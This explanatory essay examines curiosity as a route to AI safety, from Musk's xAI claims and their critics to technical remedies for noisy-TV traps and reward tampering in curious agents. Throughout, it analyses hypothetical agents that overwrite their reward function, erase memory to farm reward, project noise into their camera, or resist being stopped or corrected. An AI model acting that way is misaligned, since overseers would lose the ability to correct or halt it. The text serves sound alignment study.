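Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way to make a very capable AI safe. When he presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said that a superintelligence should be as curious and truthful as possible, because to such a mind "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". According to Fortune (2023), he added that the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined are probably less interesting than people. He also preferred curiosity to writing a moral code into the AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

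Musk still held this view in October 2026. In *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview published by the news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), he names the pursuit of truth and a deep curiosity about the universe as the most important principles for a safe AI. He expects humans to lose control of machines far more intelligent than themselves. He thinks a curious superintelligence would treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them.

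The blogger Scott Alexander likes the aim of xAI's alignment plan but rejects the plan itself in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their research usually harms the flies. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It could also learn all it wanted about people and move on, or decide that simulated people took fewer resources to study.

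Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give an AI the right kind of curiosity. An AI trained to act curiously might explore jungles and distant moons, but turn out to want to know where every atom in the solar system is. It could achieve this most easily by emptying the solar system. Or its curiosity might depend on a mathematical measure of complexity. People are more complex than moon rocks by such a measure, but random noise is more complex than people, so the AI might want to replace people with noise. Alexander calls this example exaggerated, but suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have some "curiosity-superstimulus" that humans would find very dull.

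*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, doubts that any simple formula could capture the kind of curiosity Musk has in mind. What people find interesting depends on what they value, so specifying human curiosity is about as hard as specifying human values. A child may love dinosaurs but find history homework boring, and most people would rather hear gossip than count the electrons in a carbon atom. Even an AI that shared human curiosity might leave poverty and disease in place to see how people cope.

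The strength of these objections depends on what the AI is curious about. If it wants surprise, the noise example holds without exaggeration, because nothing humanity does could produce more expected surprise than a television screen on which every picture is equally likely. Musk compares people with asteroids but not with such a screen. If the AI wants information, noise has no appeal and Musk's case is better, since eight billion people offer far more to learn than bare rock does. But the AI would then maintain the nature reserve only if it learned more by watching people than by experimenting on them, and never ran out of questions. Musk's remarks give no reason to expect either.

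Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop. An AI built only to be curious would have no reason to obey an order to stop, and if it wanted endless surprise, it would have a reason to prevent anyone from giving that order.

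## Whether the remedies for one problem work on the other

If watching a noisy TV and tampering with a reward were the same problem, a cure for either should help with both. Most proposed cures address only one, so trying each cure on the other problem is a useful test. A cure that removes only one problem is more informative than a cure that removes both, because a single remedy can remove two faults with different causes, as switching off the curiosity reward would.

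### Rewarding progress or novelty

Schmidhuber's remedy from 1991 was to reward the predictor's improvement instead of its error. If E is the predictor's average error in some part of the environment, the reward for learning progress at each step is

r = E(before the update) − E(after the update)

At the four-channel TV, the average surprise falls from 2.25 to 2 bits as the predictor learns the odds. An agent that watches forever therefore earns 0.25 bits in total. In the corridor, surprise falls from 5 bits to zero, so exploring it earns 5 bits. The corridor is now the better choice at every discount factor.

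The difficulty is measuring E. Burda and colleagues avoided learning-progress methods because they need a lot of computation and are hard to run on many copies of an environment at once. Hou and colleagues base their own learning-progress method on evidence that people monitor their progress as they explore. In 2025 they still described robust exploration near noisy TVs as an open problem.

Burda and colleagues changed what the predictor has to predict. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each image x into a list of numbers, f(x). The predictor learns to produce the same list, and the reward is the squared distance between the two:

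r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The same picture always produces the same list of numbers, though the numbers have no meaning. The predictor no longer forecasts what comes next, so it faces no randomness. Its error on the TV's four pictures approaches zero as it sees them repeatedly. The best agent trained this way often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In the same game, the prediction-error agent had ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

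But RND measures novelty rather than learning. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a TV with an endless supply of new pictures could keep such an agent watching forever. The agent could also neglect a place where familiar scenes follow one another in unfamiliar ways.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports the first of these weaknesses in practice. Agents playing Super Mario and Space Invaders were given an extra action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Agents using RND and agents using inverse dynamics features both fell into the trap. The paper attributes RND's failure to the large number of different pictures.

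### Subtracting the noise

Their own remedy keeps the forecast of the next image and adds a forecast of how noisy it will be. For each pixel x, the predictor gives an expected value x̂ and a variance σ̂². The reward is the average over all pixels of

(x − x̂)² − ησ̂²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. For a pixel that a fair coin sets to 0 or 1, the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so with η = 1 the pixel earns nothing. The training formula divides each squared error by the predicted variance and adds a charge that grows with the variance. The predictor therefore does best by predicting a high variance only where its errors stay large.

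In the test with pairs of handwritten digits, this brought the reward for the random digits down to the level of the predictable zeros. In the grid worlds of four and six rooms, a noise action had almost stopped prediction-error agents from exploring, but it had little effect on the new agents. The digit results come from three runs and the grid-world results from five. In Super Mario and Space Invaders, with η = 2 and no reward except curiosity, the new agents did better than all three rival methods when the noise action was available. Without it, RND and inverse dynamics features did better than the new agents.

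The Atari game Bank Heist contains such a trap. The player drives a getaway car through mazes to reach banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An agent with inverse dynamics features kept driving in and out of mazes, dropping dynamite whose explosions it could not predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but its coverage of the maze fell sharply. With noise subtraction, the agent covered more of the maze and scored fewer points.

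The predicted variance may not match the noise exactly. If it also includes error that more training could remove, the reward disappears from places where the agent could still learn something. The estimates are also least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where an exploring agent most needs them.

In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to RND, that the rate at which its reward shrinks with repeated visits depends on the details of training. In their version, the target's output varies at random around a fixed average. The predictor learns from these noisy samples, but the reward is the squared distance between its prediction and the average, so the noise doesn't keep the reward high. For an ideal predictor, the expected reward after n visits is proportional to 1/n. It therefore behaves like a reward based on visit counts,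 which can favour variety over learning, as it does in Viteri and colleagues' alarm environment.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods in three environments with no task reward. In two of them, RND reached more states than an agent that relied on random variation in its actions, but it failed in the third, a spiral maze. The paper's own method, which estimates how uncertain the agent is about the long-run value of its actions, matched or beat every other method in all three. These experiments measure how far an agent explores, which is a different skill from resisting noise.

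### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Another approach lets the agent earn something for reaching the TV but makes it pay the reward back if it stays. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Suppose the TV has a potential of 2, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. Walking up to the TV earns 1.98. Each further step there costs 0.02, and over an endless stay these costs have a discounted total of 1.98, so the agent ends up with nothing. Every other route cancels in the same way. The policy that is best for the combined reward is therefore also best for the task.

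Lidayan and colleagues extend this idea, which dates from 1999, to potentials that depend on everything the agent has observed. For ordinary reinforcement learning, their guarantee requires a potential that never falls and has an upper limit. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and after that it can make a bad policy look at most slightly better than a good one.

They then rebuilt the curiosity reward from two potentials. One is the prediction error of a model that stays fixed during each episode, and it draws the agent towards unfamiliar places. The other is the highest accuracy the learned predictor has reached so far on a fixed set of test transitions. They tested this in a world of eight states with a reward at the far end. An action called "watch TV" switched the agent at random between two states near the start. When ordinary curiosity had a high enough weight, the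 agent reliably settled at the TV and earned almost no task reward. With the rebuilt version, it found the reward sooner than an agent with no curiosity and did not get stuck.

This was a tiny environment, but Metoyer cites a study of larger grid worlds in which a correction with the same aim reduced some reward hacking by curious agents. However, Metoyer's own results are a reason not to rely on such guarantees, since a proof about the best policy doesn't show that training will find it. The rewards for reducing needs also cancelled over an episode, and the reset action added very little to the best plan, yet nearly every run with that action failed.

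### Judging the future by today's reward function

The main remedy for reward function tampering is to make the agent judge possible futures by the reward function it has now. Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF optimization, and trace it to Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. Let Sₜ be the state and Θₜ the reward function's parameters at time t. A standard agent adds up the rewards R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so it can gain by changing Θ. A modified agent choosing at time k adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead. In the grid world with one diamond and three rocks in the goal area, flipping the sign for rocks would raise the reward from −2 to 4. The arrangement would still be worth −2 under the agent's current function, so the agent has no reason to flip the sign.

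For an agent that seeks surprise, Θ includes the predictor. The modified agent estimates how much future observations would surprise its current predictor if that predictor never learned anything more. At a discount factor of 0.99, the four-channel TV is still worth 200 bits. The agent now greatly overestimates the corridor, because without learning there would be 5 bits of surprise at every step, or 500 bits in total. The agent enters the corridor, and its estimate falls to 250 bits after one step and 125 after two. The agent then returns to the TV and stays there.

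An ordinary surprise seeker's best plan was also to spend two steps in the corridor and then watch the TV for ever, so the remedy has changed the agent's estimates but not its behaviour.

The remedy does work on tampering by the same agent. Wiping the predictor's memory would make old sights surprising to the wiped predictor but not to the present one, so the agent has no reason to do it. This separates the two problems within a single agent. The remedy does not cover every kind of tampering, however, because random patterns projected into the camera would surprise the present predictor as much as a later one. Everitt and Hutter likewise treat input tampering as a separate problem that needs its own remedy.

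Curiosity needs the version of Everitt and Hutter's agent that plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later choices. This version neither seeks changes to the function nor resists them. The other version takes into account that if its reward function changes, its later choices will follow the new one. It therefore has a reason to keep the function as it is, and in their grid world it avoids the user who would correct it. A curious agent of this type could have a reason to stop its predictor from learning.

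### A secure channel

Designers can also put the reward process out of the agent's reach, as Lenat did with the code that judged Eurisko's success. Everitt and Hutter don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way round most defences.

Even perfect security would not stop a curious agent from getting stuck at a noisy TV, because its prediction error is already measured accurately. Designers also can't completely secure a reward process that includes a learning predictor. Locking the predictor's memory would stop the agent from erasing it directly, but the agent could still walk back and forth between two rooms so that a small predictor keeps forgetting them.

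### Learning the same bit twice

Rewarding an agent for learning removes the appeal of noise, but it can also give the agent a reason to forget. Suppose a lamp in a closed cupboard is always on or always off, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. The agent gains 1 bit of information by opening the cupboard. If it then erases the answer from its memory and looks again, it can earn another bit.

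At a discount factor of 0.99, looking once is worth 1 bit. Alternating between looking and erasing at each step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50 bits, although the agent never knows more about the lamp than it did after the first look.

This depends on several assumptions. The agent must be able to erase what it knows about the lamp without erasing the plan or habit of doing so, and it must be able to look at the lamp again. It must also value future rewards as it will receive them at the time, not by its present beliefs. Finally, the reward must not charge it for forgetting. The totals below leave out discounting:

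| What the reward counts | First look | Erasing | Second look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gains and losses | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| New records only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the reward is the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, erasing the answer subtracts 1 bit from the reward, so the trick gains nothing. But a program that computes the reward only when an observation arrives would not count this loss, nor would one that replaces negative values with zero. Some measures could even reward the erasure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones is never negative, and going from 50% to 99% confidence scores about 0.92 bits, while going back to 50% scores about 2.3 bits.

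Lidayan and colleagues' formal model rules out gaining reward by forgetting and relearning, because the potential depends on the whole history and no action can remove an event from the history. Real algorithms keep only a partial memory, so the best-accuracy-so-far potential is more useful in practice. Lidayan and colleagues chose it so that the potential would never fall, but it also means that relearning earns no reward until the predictor beats its previous best accuracy. An agent that could erase the record of that accuracy along with its memory could still gain reward by relearning, so the record needs to be stored where the agent can't erase it. This potential, a remedy for curiosity traps, therefore works best with secure storage, a remedy for tampering.

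Judging by present beliefs also removes the motive, but it has to be done in a way that leaves the agent a reason to explore. If the agent imagines a future in which its predictor never learns, it expects no learning progress anywhere and has no such reason. Everitt and Hutter mention a more general version, in which the agent relies on its current learning *process*. In the lamp example, the agent would work out what a second look would teach it if it still had its full record of observations. It would expect to learn nothing, because the record already includes the first look.

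The lamp is hypothetical, but some trained agents have done comparable things without touching their memories. Metoyer's farming agents dropped a key so they could pick it up again. In Bank Heist, leaving the maze made the agent's knowledge of the banks' positions out of date. A reward for knowing where things are now would have a similar weakness at the TV, because each press of the remote would provide 2 new bits about the current channel. Information gain avoids the trap only if it counts knowledge of rules that stay the same.

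Erasing part of a network is not always harmful. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the networks directing exploration gradually lost their ability to adapt, so they periodically mixed random weights into these networks. The agent then explored more. The researchers did not do this to the network that learns which states are familiar, so the agent did not start treating familiar states as new.

Agents built on large language models can forget without any tampering. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that such an agent is curious only if it has a model of its environment that improves through interaction, and if it chooses actions because it expects them to improve that model. They also require the improvement to outlast the context window, the amount of text the language model can take in at once. An agent whose knowledge is only in that window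 loses it when the text is cleared. If a reward for learning ignored the loss, the agent could earn the reward again by relearning the same facts.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard's remedy for the delusion box is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* gives the example of an owner whose dogs are out of sight and silent. The owner believes they are resting in the kitchen and cares about how they are, not about seeing or hearing them. A film on television gives its viewer false observations but changes only the viewer's model of a make-believe world.

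Hibbard proved that an agent in a small artificial world would not delude itself. The world has three switches that follow a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent sees two of the switches and gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses the position of the third. It can also replace what it sees with values of its own choice, a simple form of delusion box. Doing this would remove the evidence it needs for its guesses and lower its expected utility. The random disruptions matter because in a deterministic world, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to look.

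It is less clear whether a utility of this kind could express curiosity, which concerns the agent's knowledge rather than the position of a switch. Hibbard's agent explores under a separate training utility function and changes to the model-based one when training ends. If the agent must keep learning, Hibbard suggests mixing the two functions or alternating between them. The proof covers only the model-based function, so a training function that rewarded surprise could still lead the agent to a noisy TV.

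Once trained, the agent still seeks some information, because watching two switches helps it guess the third. It would have no reason to watch a noisy TV in the same room, since the pictures would not help it guess. But the agent is curious only as a means to an end, so it would also ignore anything else that did not improve its guesses.

A designer who wanted knowledge for its own sake could treat the agent's memory as part of the world and make utility depend on how accurately the predictor describes the maze. Everitt and Hutter's version of Hibbard's idea, which calculates reward from the agent's beliefs, suits this purpose well. If utility scored the knowledge the agent has at each step, instead of each act of learning, watching a fully understood TV would add nothing and erasing a memory would lower the score.

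Such a utility can therefore express a kind of curiosity, but it brings other problems. The agent could make the maze easier to describe by knocking down its walls. A fixed set of recorded transitions, like the one Lidayan and colleagues used, would remove that incentive, but the agent would then care only about what was in the set. The agent could also have a reason to resist anyone who wanted to erase its memory. Everitt and Hutter also warn that an agent may be able to game a reward function that misinterprets its beliefs.

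Changing the objective from surprise to knowledge keeps this agent from getting stuck on the TV. If its utility were the amount of unpredictability in the room, it would still prefer the TV on, even if it computed that amount from a perfectly accurate model of the world.

The two sets of remedies overlap most when an agent tampers in order to produce noise, because a reward for information gain removes that motive too. The table gives the results for a surprise-seeking agent after each change. A remedy "works" if it removes the reason for the behaviour or makes the behaviour impossible:

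| Remedy | Watching a noisy TV | Projecting noise into the camera | Erasing memory | Overwriting the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress or information gain | Works | Works | Can create the motive | No help |
| Random network distillation | Works if the pictures repeat | Works if the patterns repeat | No help | No help |
| Subtracting estimated noise | Works if the estimate is good | Works if the estimate is good | No help | No help |
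| Shaping with a best-so-far record | Works | Works | Works if the record is safe | No help |
| Judging by the current reward function | No help | No help | Works | Works |
| Utility from a world model | Works if it replaces surprise | Works if it replaces surprise | Works if the goal depends on memory | Works |
| Secure reward channel | No help | Works only if it protects the lens | Works against direct erasure | Works while the security holds |
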